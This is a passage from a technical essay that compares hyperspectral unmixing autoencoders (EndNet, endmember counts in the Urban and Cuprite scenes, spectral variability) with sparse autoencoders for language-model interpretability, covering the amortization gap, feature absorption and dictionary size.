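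*EndNet* (Ozkan, Kaya and Akar, 2017) meets the constraints without a softmax. Its encoder scores each material by the spectral angle between the pixel and a learned set of weights, then centres and rescales each material's scores over a batch of pixels. A ReLU removes the negative scores, and the encoder keeps only the two largest of the rest. Dividing these by their sum gives abundances that add up to 1, with exact zeros for the other materials. Apart from the division, this is a TopK SAE with k = 2. The encoder can't correctly unmix a pixel with more than two materials, such as the earlier one with 20% water, 50% soil and 30% tree.

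Ozkan and colleagues also removed all offsets. When they trained a conventional autoencoder on an image of the University of Pavia, its offset looked like one of the endmembers. An offset amounts to a material present in every pixel, which is rarely realistic. It also makes the endmembers ambiguous when the abundances sum to 1. Adding a spectrum c to every endmember then adds c to the reconstruction, so subtracting c from the offset leaves the output unchanged. Many different sets of endmembers would therefore give the same reconstruction.

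For the initial weights, they recommend endmembers from VCA or a similar algorithm, which they found made training converge faster and improved the results.

### Differences of data and differences of habit

A TopK SAE computes z = TopK(U(h − c)) and ĥ = Dz + c, where TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE keeps each score that exceeds its atom's learned threshold, so the number of active atoms can vary.

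| | Unmixing autoencoder | SAE | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the code | 1 | not fixed | data |
| Size of the code | r, usually far below p | K, usually far above m | data, if the layer is in superposition |
| Decoder | Ea | Dz + c | data |
| Length of the decoder's columns | free | 1 | data |
| Encoder | one or more layers | usually one layer | partly habit |
| Score | inner product, or angle in EndNet | inner product | habit |
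| Initial weights | often from a geometric algorithm | usually random | habit |
| Loss | squared error, spectral angle or both | squared error, sometimes with a sparsity penalty | partly habit |

Of the first four differences, all but the size of the code arise because abundances have a fixed total and an SAE's code does not. The fixed total lets the columns of E hold actual reflectances, while an SAE's atoms need a fixed length. An SAE's atoms also can't absorb its offset, because a vector added to every atom would contribute a different amount whenever the code's total changed.

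The other differences are choices that either field could try.

### A loss that ignores brightness

The spectral-angle loss is the angle between the pixel and its reconstruction,

θ = arccos( x·x̂ / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖) ).

Multiplying either spectrum by a positive number leaves the spectral angle θ unchanged. This is useful on uneven ground, where a slope facing away from the sun reflects less light in every band. Suppose a pixel of pure soil is half as bright as usual, with spectrum (0.1, 0.15, 0.2) instead of (0.2, 0.3, 0.4). With the usual soil and grass spectra as endmembers, minimizing squared error under the sum-to-one constraint gives 67% soil and 33% grass. Minimizing the spectral angle gives 100% soil, because the pixel's spectrum points in the same direction as the usual soil spectrum.

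The loss can't separate materials whose spectra differ only in scale. The spectra of a dark rock (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and a bright one (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) point in the same direction, as do all their mixtures, so the loss is the same whatever proportions the model assigns to the two rocks.

Even when materials have different directions, the spectral angle alone does not determine the endmembers' relative brightness, so it does not determine the abundances either. Suppose training makes the soil endmember twice as bright as it should be, (0.4, 0.6, 0.8). A pixel that is half soil and half grass then has zero loss at one-third soil and two-thirds grass, because doubling the endmember compensates for halving the soil-to-grass ratio. The same adjustment works for every pixel in the scene. EndNet's loss combines the angle with squared error and sparsity penalties. The squared error can determine the brightness,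 but it also brings back some sensitivity to shade.

### The length of an activation

For activations, a loss that ignores scale would discard the overall strength of the features. A lone feature would have the same loss at strength 0.2 as at strength 5, and with several features, only the ratios between their strengths would affect the loss. Some SAE training already comes close to this. Nelson and colleagues, for example, first scale every activation to length 1. The squared error is then sin²θ if the reconstruction has the best possible length, where θ is the angle between the activation and its reconstruction.

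Whether this loses anything important depends on how the network uses the length. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its length, up to a constant, before passing it to the next component. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping lengths did. Length still has some influence because later layers add their outputs to the unscaled vector, and the same addition turns a longer vector less. For example, adding (0, 1) turns (1, 0) by 45° but (10, 0) by only about 6°.

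They kept the squared-error loss and changed the encoder's score to

eᵇ ‖h‖ᵃ cos(h, uᵢ) + bᵢ,

where h is the activation after subtracting the decoder's offset and uᵢ is the encoder's direction for atom i. Training chooses the exponent a. At a = 1 the score is an ordinary inner product, up to a common scale, and at a = 0 it depends only on direction, as in EndNet. Fixing a at 0 made training collapse, because the decoder still had to restore the length and the code no longer carried it. When a was free to change, it settled at about 0.26 on the language model Qwen3-8B. The runs started from a = 0, which may have helped to keep it low.

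The new score barely changed the reconstruction error. But when a classifier recognized a category of text from a single atom, a version that learns a separate exponent for each atom raised accuracy from 66.7% to 81.3%. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to atoms that the ordinary SAE uses to detect long activations. Reweighting the loss to give activations of different lengths equal influence on training closed at most 7% of the gap, which suggests that the score matters more than the loss.

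The benefit depends on the model, layer and task. The gain on Gemma-2-2B was only 3.4 percentage points, and the ordinary SAE did better at recognizing sentiment and in deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization. A language model successfully explained about a fifth of the individual atoms under either score.

### The amortization gap

If the dictionary D is fixed, finding the best code for an activation h is the same problem that SUnSAL solves for each pixel. The best code minimizes Q, which is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the code's entries. Minimizing Q separately for every activation is slow, so an SAE uses a single encoder that produces a code in one pass. Statisticians call this amortization, because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all later uses. The amortization gap is the amount by which Q for the encoder's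 code exceeds the minimum. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes SAEs as an amortized approximation to sparse coding, with no gap only if the encoder is flexible and well trained enough to find an optimal code for every activation.

A simple iterative solver shows what the encoder leaves out. It starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← max(0, z + η(Dᵀ(h − Dz) − λ)),

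where η is a step size. The first step gives max(0, ηDᵀh − ηλ), which has the form of an SAE's encoder, with a matrix, an offset and a ReLU. Later steps account for what the active atoms already explain. Take the three features at 120° and the activation from the code (1, 1, 0), with η = 2/3 and a negligible λ. The first two strengths are 0.33 after one step, 0.56 after two and 0.70 after three, and they approach 1. The one-pass readout described earlier, ReLU(Wᵀh), gives 0.5. Doubling its weights would correct this code, but a lone feature of strength 1 would then come out as 2.

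O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that no such encoder can recover every sparse code exactly when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active at once. This holds even when the dictionary allows a solver to recover the codes.

In the triangle example, suppose the encoder's row u reads feature 1 correctly. Its output must not change when feature 2 or 3 is active alongside feature 1, so u has to be perpendicular to w₂ and w₃. But these two vectors span the plane, so u can only be the zero vector. Pixels don't have this problem, because the endmembers span only a small part of the space. In the VCA example, dividing a pixel's score along (5, 0, −1) by 0.6 gives the exact soil share of any mixture of soil and grass. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, and an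 encoder might still do well if the difficult combinations never occur.

Some errors in a code come from the ambiguity of the activation rather than from the encoder. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes features that shrink or vanish when an encoder without offsets uses the transposed dictionary. In one example, the triangle's features have strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). The sparsest code for that activation is (0.4, 0.2, 0), so a solver would recover the second feature but still miss the third. In another example, two opposite features have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and the encoder returns 0.2 and 0. A solver would return the same code, so the amortization gap is zero and the whole error comes from the ambiguity of the activation.

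Cui and colleagues state that the transposed dictionary is an optimal encoder for such layouts at any sparsity. This isn't true of the triangle, because once two features sometimes occur together, slightly larger weights in the encoder and decoder reduce the average error. The paper's result for extremely sparse features, which almost never occur together, doesn't have this problem.

### Replacing the encoder with a solver

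*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that selects atoms and then fits their strengths by least squares. The dictionary's special design, which needs few parameters, let the solver select all its atoms at once. The two methods agreed on roughly 82% of the active atoms. Refitting the strengths reduced the relative error by 0.024 and made computation 2.6 times slower. With an ordinary dense dictionary, the solver selected atoms one at a time and was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

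In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a solver helps when features appear in new combinations. They made artificial activations from up to 10,000 features and kept some combinations out of the training data. When a faster version of the iterative solver above was given the true dictionary, a classifier could use its codes to tell whether a chosen feature was strong, with about 97% accuracy on the new combinations. The solver recovered the features no better than an SAE's own encoder when it used the dictionary the SAE had learned, in which many atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions.

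Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck, not the encoder. But the SAE learned its dictionary while using the weak encoder, so the two are harder to separate than their conclusion suggests. Results on small problems improved when they also used the solver during training, alternating between codes and dictionary. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the correlation between true and recovered strengths rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 samples, while more data didn't close the gap for SAEs. At 5,000 features the alternating method failed too, and the average cosine similarity between its atoms and the true ones was only about 0.25.

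The alternating method was also tested on language models, with a classifier that used the codes to sort texts. On Gemma-2-2B, the classifier averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight datasets with these codes, 94.6% with codes from a TopK SAE, and 95.6% with the raw activations. On the smaller Pythia-70M, all three were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. The tests didn't deliberately include new combinations. They also changed the dictionary and the solver together, so they don't measure the separate benefit of either one.

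Nelson and colleagues applied orthogonal matching pursuit to the dictionaries of separately trained SAEs and measured how much the active atoms overlapped between runs. On their simpler synthetic data, with negative strengths allowed, the solver raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914. On Pythia-160M, it lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398 for the same design and from 0.398 to 0.350 for the ordinary TopK SAE. This may be because small differences between two dictionaries can change which of two similar atoms the solver picks first, which affects every later choice. The encoder's codes were more stable than the solver's on Pythia-160M, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

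O'Neill and colleagues compared the interpretability of dictionary atoms on GPT-2 Small. One language model wrote an explanation of each atom, and another used it to predict which texts would activate the atom. The median F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms, was about 0.6 for an SAE and for an iterative solver with its own dictionary. An SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder scored 0.83. O'Neill and colleagues hadn't optimized the solver and don't explain why the hidden layer helped.

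They connect the usual one-layer encoder to a worry that a stronger one might extract features the language model doesn't use. They show that a stronger encoder can remain interpretable, but this doesn't resolve the worry, because a feature can be easy to explain even if the model doesn't use it.

### What constrained least squares can offer

Once unmixing analysts have the endmembers, they usually solve for the weights by running fully constrained least squares on each pixel. A typical solver starts with a guess at which abundances are zero, fits the others by least squares, and revises the guess until no revision reduces the error. The problem is convex and small, and there is no λ to choose. Samson has 9,025 pixels with three abundances each, whereas the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries of Barin-Pacela and colleagues allow up to 16,384 strengths per activation.

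The same least-squares step can replace the encoder of an unmixing autoencoder after training. If the loss was mainly the spectral angle, the analyst has to correct the endmembers' brightness first, and shaded pixels will again cause errors like the 67% soil above. Least squares also can't correct wrong endmembers, such as the mixture that a vertex search returns as "soil" when no pixel is pure. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same limitation when they ran their solver on an SAE's dictionary.

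For SAEs, the refit is the part most worth adopting. The encoder selects the active atoms, and non-negative least squares then recalculates their strengths. With 40 active atoms in 768 dimensions, there are more equations than unknowns, as there are for a pixel. In the triangle, the encoder selects features 1 and 2 correctly but at half strength, and the refit restores both to 1. Refitting can't correct a wrong selection, and the small gain in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that it won't improve results dramatically.

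A full search for the best code is too slow for routine use, and so far it has not improved feature recovery from a dictionary that an SAE has already learned. It is more useful for finding the source of errors on a sample of activations. If the solver reaches a much lower Q than the encoder, a better encoder could improve the codes. Otherwise, the remaining reconstruction error comes from the dictionary or the sparsity setting, and a better encoder for the same dictionary would hardly reduce it.

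## How many parts are there? The Urban and Cuprite scenes

Training an SAE requires choosing the dictionary size and sparsity setting beforehand, just as most unmixing algorithms need the number of endmembers, r, as an input. In remote sensing we can compare how people make this choice, because many papers use the same few images but report different numbers of materials in them.

### Four, five or six materials

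An airborne sensor called HYDICE recorded the Urban scene over Copperas Cove, Texas, in October 1995. The image has 307 by 307 pixels, each covering 2 by 2 metres of ground, and 162 usable bands. According to Zhu, early papers accepted four endmembers: asphalt road, grass, tree and roof. Later ones divided "asphalt road" into asphalt and soil, and "roof" into two kinds, which made six. Zhu added a version with five, which separates soil from asphalt but keeps a single roof. (Zhu calls the second kind of roof "roof 2/shadow". It is probably the material that other labels call metal, for which most methods in the comparison by Garrett and colleagues returned shadows.)

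All three versions have stayed in use. *An Augmented Linear Mixing Model to Address Spectral Variability for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2018) uses four endmembers, *Constrained Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing incorporating Endmember Independence* (2020) uses five, and *Endmember Extraction from Hyperspectral Images Using Self-Dictionary Approach with Linear Programming* (2024) uses six.

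The number of endmembers in the reference affects how accurate a method appears. Zhu scored five methods against each version. The average spectral angle of L½-NMF, a factorization method that penalizes the square roots of the abundances, was 13.0° with four endmembers, 5.5° with five and 7.0° with six. VCA's average rose from 22.2° to 29.7° and then 31.4°. Most of L½-NMF's error with four endmembers came from roof, which was 33° off, but 5° off when there were five. The method probably used one of its four endmembers for soil, leaving none for roof. VCA got worse mainly because its soil estimate was 61° off once soil was included.

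### Ten, twelve or fourteen minerals

Cuprite is a mining area in Nevada that NASA's AVIRIS sensor recorded from the air. For the part of the image that most unmixing papers use, the paper that introduced VCA reports 14 minerals, the paper that introduced L½-NMF reports 10, and Zhu adopted a third count of 12. Some of the minerals counted are variants of the same mineral with almost the same spectrum. Zhu's list includes two kaolinites, and Zhu mentions another very similar pair.

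The number of materials is uncertain even in a smaller crop of Cuprite. Vila, Schniter and Meola (2015), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing via Turbo Bilinear Approximate Message Passing*, studied an 80 by 80 pixel crop and followed an earlier paper in assuming five materials. A mineral map of the area shows only four, two of them kaolinites that differ in how well they have crystallized. The earlier paper had proposed sphene as the fifth, but none of the algorithms found a spectrum close to it. Vila and colleagues also let their method choose the number, by rewarding a better fit and penalizing each extra material. It chose five, which agrees with the assumption, but the fifth material remains unidentified.

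Zhu explains why inspecting the ground more closely wouldn't produce a definitive list of endmembers. If an endmember had to be a chemically pure substance, a scene could contain thousands, too many to estimate from the image. What counts as pure therefore depends on the problem, as it did for brick.

### Counting directions above the noise

Some algorithms nevertheless estimate r from the image alone. Without noise, r linearly independent endmembers confine all the pixels to r dimensions. Noise spreads the pixels into the other dimensions too, so an algorithm has to determine which directions contain more than noise. It uses eigenvalues, which give the average squared size of the data along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

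Virtual dimensionality usually refers to the result of the Harsanyi–Farrand–Chang method (HFC). HFC computes one list of eigenvalues from the pixels as they are and another after subtracting the mean pixel. Noise averages to zero, so subtracting the mean doesn't change the eigenvalues that come from noise alone. Reflected light has a non-zero mean, so the eigenvalues that contain signal are larger in the first list. HFC compares the lists position by position and counts the differences that are too large to be chance, given a false-alarm probability set by the analyst. *Unsupervised Diffusion and Volume Maximization-Based Clustering of Hyperspectral Images* (2022) warns that the result is highly sensitive to such settings and to small changes in the spectra.

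HySime has no settings. It predicts each band from all the others and treats what it can't predict as noise. It then keeps each direction in which the signal has more power than the noise, because discarding that direction would remove more signal than noise.

In *Estimating the Intrinsic Dimension of Hyperspectral Images Using an Eigen-Gap Approach* (2015), Halimi, Honeine and colleagues compared these with two newer methods. One applies a threshold from random matrix theory to the eigenvalues. The other, their own, finds the point where the gaps between successive eigenvalues become small. They tested the methods on images of farmland at Indian Pines in Indiana, a forest at Villelongue in France, and a larger piece of Cuprite. The ranges below cover three false-alarm probabilities. Whitening rescales the data so that the noise is equally strong in every direction.

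| | Cuprite | Indian Pines | Villelongue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the reference | at least 18 | at least 16 | at least 12 |
| HFC | 18–22 | 22–26 | 31–42 |
| HFC after whitening | 19–22 | 18 | 14–16 |
| HySime | 20 | 14 | 9 |
| Random-matrix threshold | 31 | 18 | 17 |
| Eigen-gap | 26 | 18 | 12 |

The first row is a weak standard. The 16 classes of Indian Pines include three of corn and three of soybean, most of which differ in how the farmer tilled the field, and one called "buildings-grass-trees-drives", whose name describes a mixture. The list is meant for people who study farmland, so an algorithm that returned 16 would have matched it partly by luck. Some references aren't independent of the estimators. *Structured Sparse Method for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2014) describes reference data for which the researchers took the number of endmembers from virtual dimensionality and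 then picked the spectra by hand.

In simulated scenes, where the true number of minerals is known, the estimate depends heavily on noise. With 15 minerals and equally strong noise in all bands, HySime's median estimate was 4 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, 9 at 25 and 14 at 50. Estimates also depend on image size. With only 100 pixels of a scene containing four minerals, every method estimated at least 66.

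A rough calculation shows how the count depends on how many pixels a material fills and how distinctive its spectrum is. Suppose a mineral completely fills a fraction q of the pixels and is absent from the rest, and let d be the length of the part of its spectrum that no combination of the other materials can reproduce. The signal power along that direction is qd². If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.01 in every direction, HySime counts the mineral only if qd² exceeds about 0.0001. A distinctive mineral with d = 0.1 then has to fill at least 1% of the pixels, and a near-duplicate with d = 0.02 has to fill 25%. In the theory behind the eigen-gap method, the signal power only has to exceed √(p/N) times the noise power, for p bands and N pixels. This factor is about 4% for the Cuprite image that Halimi and colleagues used, so the near-duplicate would have to fill only about 1% of the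 pixels. The two methods can therefore return different counts even if both are given the exact noise statistics.

Detecting a material somewhere in a scene is also much easier than mapping it. In an unconstrained least-squares fit, the estimate of a mineral's abundance in a single pixel has a standard error from noise of σ/d, which is 0.1 for the distinctive mineral but 0.5, or half the pixel, for the near-duplicate. Thousands of pixels together may be enough to detect a second kind of kaolinite even though the map of where it lies is mostly noise. The total for both kaolinites can still be accurate, because errors in one largely cancel errors in the other.

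This is the main risk of setting r too high. The extra endmembers may also represent outliers or shadows, and Garrett and colleagues note that the spectra become less clear as their number grows. If r is too low, two materials share a spectrum or one is missing, as roof probably was in Zhu's test. Each endmember must also represent more varied ground.

### How large should a dictionary be?

An eigenvalue count can't give the number of features in a superposed layer, because it can never exceed the layer's m dimensions.

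Researchers can instead enlarge the dictionary and watch the reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues report a fit by Engels and colleagues for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained fraction of the variance is

0.186 + 2.708 K^(−0.317)

for a dictionary of K atoms. This gives 31% for 16,384 atoms and 22% for about a million. The curve has no kink at which the dictionary would be complete. A comparison by Gao and colleagues comes closer to a noise test. They trained SAEs on random Gaussian data and on activations from GPT-2 Small, and found that the error fell with K to the power −0.04 on the random data and −0.26 on the activations. So a larger dictionary does pick up structure that noise doesn't have, but we can't tell from this how many features make up the structure.

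Minimizing the training objective doesn't give the right number of atoms, even when there is one. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues also describe, drew data from two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. The error plus sparsity penalty was lower for a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 atoms than for the best dictionary of two atoms, at every penalty weight up to about 7. A larger SAE may therefore divide a concept into ten atoms even though there is no such division in the network.

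### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several more specific atoms replace one general atom, usually as the dictionary grows. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A is for Absorption* from an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. The SAE has separate atoms for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", but no single atom that covers both. They don't consider this a problem in itself, because both atoms are easy to recognize and a user might want either two separate atoms or one general one.

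Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE for the same model has an atom that seems to mean "starts with S". As a detector, it has an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on the token "short", which the model can spell. An atom for the word "short" activates instead, and it points slightly in the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 to a linear probe for that property. This is only about a fifth of the main atom's similarity, but the "short" atom is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction. Deleting the "short" atom made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the atom's component along the probe's direction, deleting the atom no longer had a significant effect.

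The sparsity penalty explains this. Let w₁ be the direction of "starts with S" and w₂ that of "short", perpendicular and of length 1, each with strength 1 when present. Suppose "short" never appears without "starts with S", and all atoms have length 1. A faithful dictionary, with atoms along w₁ and w₂, represents w₁ + w₂ with two active atoms at a total strength of 2. A dictionary with atoms along w₁ and w₁ + w₂ uses only the latter, at a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstruct perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the dictionary whose "starts with S" atom is off whenever the word is short.

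Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features appeared independently, a four-atom SAE recovered all of them. When the researchers changed one feature so that it appeared only with another, without changing how often it appeared, the SAE absorbed the more common feature into the rarer one's atom. The other two features were unaffected.

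To measure absorption in language models, they looked for tokens whose first letter the linear probe identified correctly while all the SAE's main atoms for that letter were off. They counted a token as absorption if one other atom clearly contributed most to the spelling and had a small component along the probe direction. In the worst SAEs, the average rate was about 0.35 of the tokens that the probe classified correctly. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They consider the figure an underestimate because it leaves out cases in which the main atom is only weakly active or several atoms share the absorbed direction. Shi and colleagues add that the thresholds were set by hand, that there is no estimate of false positives, and that the evidence from language models covers only first letters.

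### Larger dictionaries contain different units

If SAEs of different sizes found the same features at different resolutions, the choice of size would matter less. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms. They moved atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Atoms with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every atom in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Shi and colleagues put the reduction from adding all of these atoms at about 10%. Atoms with a higher similarity tended to increase the error because they duplicated what was already there, but they could replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

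Some of the replacements resembled several small-SAE atoms at once, as though the larger SAE had combined concepts instead of dividing them. Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 atoms and explained 55% of the variance in the first SAE's 49,152, using about four of its atoms for each. An atom for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The penalty encourages such combinations for the same reason it encourages absorption, because one active atom is penalized less than three are.

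In a control, two SAEs with 3,072 atoms each and different random seeds had much more in common. Of the atoms in the first, 94% had a counterpart in the second with a similarity of at least 0.7. Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce one set of units for every purpose, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. But the result concerns SAEs more than networks. An atom that decomposes neatly may still correspond to something the network uses as a unit, and Shi and colleagues point out that the SAE used to decompose the atoms only reconstructed them, and that the decomposition was not tested on activations or behaviour.

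### The wrong number of active atoms

Sparsity also causes errors. According to Shi and colleagues, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that SAEs with too few active atoms mix correlated features, that SAEs with too many can learn other meaningless mixtures, and that many commonly used SAEs have too few.

Both errors occur even with two perpendicular features and two atoms. Suppose each feature appears alone in 40% of activations and both appear together in the other 20%, always at strength 1, so that 1.2 features are active on average. A TopK SAE that allows one active atom can't reconstruct the joint activations exactly. Leaving offsets aside, its best dictionary keeps one atom correct and turns the other 22.5° towards it, which lowers the average squared error from the correct dictionary's 0.2 to 0.117. If the SAE allows two active atoms, the correct dictionary reconstructs everything, but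 so does one whose atoms are each turned 10° outwards. Any two directions that enclose the data work equally well, as with the invented soil spectrum at the start, because using one atom instead of two no longer lowers the loss.

A dictionary that is too small also mixes correlated features, an effect known as hedging, while a large, sparse one tends to produce absorption. In the first-letter tests, SAEs with very few active atoms had detectors that were usually right when active but missed many cases. Detectors in SAEs with many active atoms missed fewer cases but were wrong more often. The cleanest detectors came from SAEs with about 25 to 50 active atoms in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, but Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal because results varied by letter.

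### How finely to divide

"How many parts are there?" is two questions. One is how many directions stand out from the noise, which has an answer for a given image, noise level and threshold. The other is how finely the user wants the materials divided. The second version of Urban has two more materials than the first only because its labels divide the same scene more finely.

The noise limits how finely a scene can usefully be divided, as the near-duplicate kaolinites show, but it doesn't determine which coarser division to use. For some reference data, the number of labels was chosen using virtual dimensionality, which treats the maximum useful number as the correct one.

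Splitting in SAEs mostly belongs to the second question. If the network represents both levels, whether to use one atom for L or two depends on what the user wants to find. Absorption is an error at either level, because a detector for words that start with S should also fire on "short".

### Keeping several levels at once

A user who needs more than one level could have a hierarchy. Earlier unmixing methods built one by dividing the pixels into two groups again and again, or by factorizing the abundances of one layer to obtain the next. The 2026 method of Garrett and colleagues fits the image at several levels at the same time and requires

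abundance of a parent = sum of the abundances of its children.

If a pixel is 30% roof at the coarse level, its two kinds of roof must add up to 30% at the fine level. Each split divides one endmember in two, and a growth procedure alternately raises and lowers a sparsity penalty to fit the tree to the scene. On Jasper Ridge, which usually has four labels, the tree shows finer distinctions within them. Garrett and colleagues report that the method beats competing algorithms on laboratory scenes, especially for abundances, and is competitive on remote sensing scenes. The user must still choose which level to read, but the choice doesn't change the coarse map. The names in the Urban versions also nest, but each version's abundances come from a separate fit, so the two roof maps needn't add up to the single one.

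The corresponding idea for SAEs is the Matryoshka SAE. Like the ordered SAE described earlier, it is trained to reconstruct the activations from only the first part of its list of atoms, but it uses a few nested lists, from a short one up to the whole dictionary, instead of every possible cut-off.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the shortest list contains the atom for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If a share δ of the first atom's contribution moves into the second, the shortest list's squared error on "short" rises by δ², while the sparsity penalty falls by about λδ. With equal weights and the atom for "starts with S" held fixed, the loss is lowest at δ ≈ λ/2, which is close to zero when λ is small. Without the shortest list, increasing δ always lowers the loss, so δ goes to 1.

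But the short list is a dictionary with too few atoms, so it is prone to hedging. In the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, the parent was active 25% of the time, including the 5% when the child was too. A list with only the parent's atom would reconstruct both features most accurately if that atom turned 13° towards the child. The longer lists pull the atom back, so the actual error would be smaller. Shi and colleagues make the more basic objection that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance and so can't show that the network uses one. This objection also applies to the unmixing tree. *Tree SAE* (2026), another hierarchical design, adds a check for combined concepts by measuring how similar each atom is to its nearest neighbour, on the assumption that close neighbours represent the same information.

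### Is absorption a missing pure pixel?

When an analyst divides "asphalt road" into asphalt and soil, the asphalt map goes to zero on bare soil because there is no asphalt there. This is splitting, though it looks like absorption. Materials in a pixel displace one another, whereas "short" and "starts with S" both apply to the same token.

Materials that never occur alone are a closer counterpart. Lichen that grows on rock, for example, might never cover more than 60% of a pixel. As with the soil that was never pure, a vertex search would return the pixel with the most lichen as "lichen", although it is 40% rock. That pixel's estimated rock abundance would then be zero, and the rock map would be most wrong where the lichen is thickest. The lichen spectrum would have absorbed part of the rock spectrum, just as the atom for "short" absorbed part of "starts with S".

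In both cases the child has no pure example. No activation contains "short" without "starts with S", so the data don't determine the direction of "short" by itself. But the causes differ. The vertex search picks the mixture because it is the most extreme pixel available. An L1 penalty couldn't cause this, since it is constant when abundances sum to 1. For an SAE, two dictionaries fit equally well, and the penalty selects the absorbing one. More varied mixtures could help an unmixing algorithm that fits an enclosing simplex, as long as there are at least three materials, but more text doesn't help an SAE if every "short" still comes with "starts with S" at the same strength.

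The SAE might also be right, if the network represents "short" with a single direction that happens to overlap with "starts with S". But the deletion experiment is evidence that the overlap is not accidental, because the model's spelling depended on it.

Researchers could adapt the sum constraint of Garrett and colleagues into a routine check for SAEs. Feature strengths have no fixed total, so a parent feature's strength needn't equal the sum of its children's, but the parent should be active whenever a child is. For any concept with known special cases, such as a language and its dialects, researchers could count how often the parent is inactive while a child is active. They could do this at any dictionary size without first deciding how many features there are.

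## One material, many spectra

Even with the right number of endmembers, the linear mixing model assumes that each material has the same spectrum everywhere in the scene, which is rarely true. *A Two-step Linear Mixing Model for Unmixing under Hyperspectral Variability* (Haijen, Koirala et al., 2025) describes the main causes of this variation. Water vapour in the air absorbs some wavelengths more than others. A slope facing the sun is brighter than one facing away, and ground lit mostly by scattered light receives a larger share of short wavelengths. Materials themselves also vary. A leaf's reflectance depends on its pigments, water content and internal structure, so the leaves of a single tree can have widely different spectra, which shift with the season and even the time of day. Wet soil is darker than dry soil, and a finely ground mineral is usually brighter than the same mineral in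 coarse grains.

If the endmembers are fixed, these changes cause errors in the estimated abundances. The half-lit soil in an earlier example came out as 33% grass, but it also left a misfit that an analyst could notice. Some errors leave no misfit. Suppose some of the grass in the running example has dried out, and its spectrum has moved from (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) to (0.15, 0.2, 0.45), exactly halfway to soil, (0.2, 0.3, 0.4). With the usual endmembers, a pixel that contains only dry grass is estimated to be 50% soil, and the reconstruction is perfect.

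### Several spectra per material

The oldest of the remedies here is to keep a library with several spectra for each material. Multiple endmember spectral mixture analysis (MESMA), which Roberts and colleagues introduced in 1998 to map chaparral in California, fits each pixel with many combinations of them and keeps the best. In its simplest form it chooses one spectrum bₗ for each of the r materials and minimizes

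‖x − (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aᵣbᵣ)‖²

over both the choice of spectra and the abundances. With three materials and 30 spectra each, there are 27,000 combinations per pixel. Haijen and colleagues consider MESMA and its variants effective only for small libraries.

Adding dry grass to the library doesn't fully solve the problem above. The pixel now fits 100% dry grass exactly, but it also still fits an equal mixture of soil and green grass. To choose between them, the method must favor solutions with fewer materials.

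Bhusal, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Group Sparsity in Hyperspectral Unmixing Using Endmember Bundles*, express such preferences as penalties on groups. A bundle is the set of spectra that represent one material. Let B hold all the bundles side by side, and let a⁽ˡ⁾ be the part of the code a that belongs to bundle l. Instead of trying combinations, the method solves one problem per pixel, minimizing

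½‖x − Ba‖² + λ[f(‖a⁽¹⁾‖) + f(‖a⁽²⁾‖) + … + f(‖a⁽ʳ⁾‖)],

where all entries of a are non-negative and sum to 1. A material's abundance is the total of its entries, and its spectrum in that pixel is the corresponding weighted average of the bundle.

The result depends on the choice of norm and of f. The group lasso uses the Euclidean length of each a⁽ˡ⁾ and no further function. For the dry grass pixel, the penalty is 1 for the correct code and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the wrong one, so it can't separate them. The sum-to-one constraint makes it ineffective here, much as it does the ordinary L1 penalty. A better choice is to sum the entries in each bundle and apply a function that flattens out, such as the square root. The penalty is then 1 for dry grass alone and 1.41 for soil with green grass. Bhusal and colleagues call this sparsity within and across groups, but the penalty depends only on each bundle's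 total, so it doesn't itself limit how many of a bundle's spectra are active.

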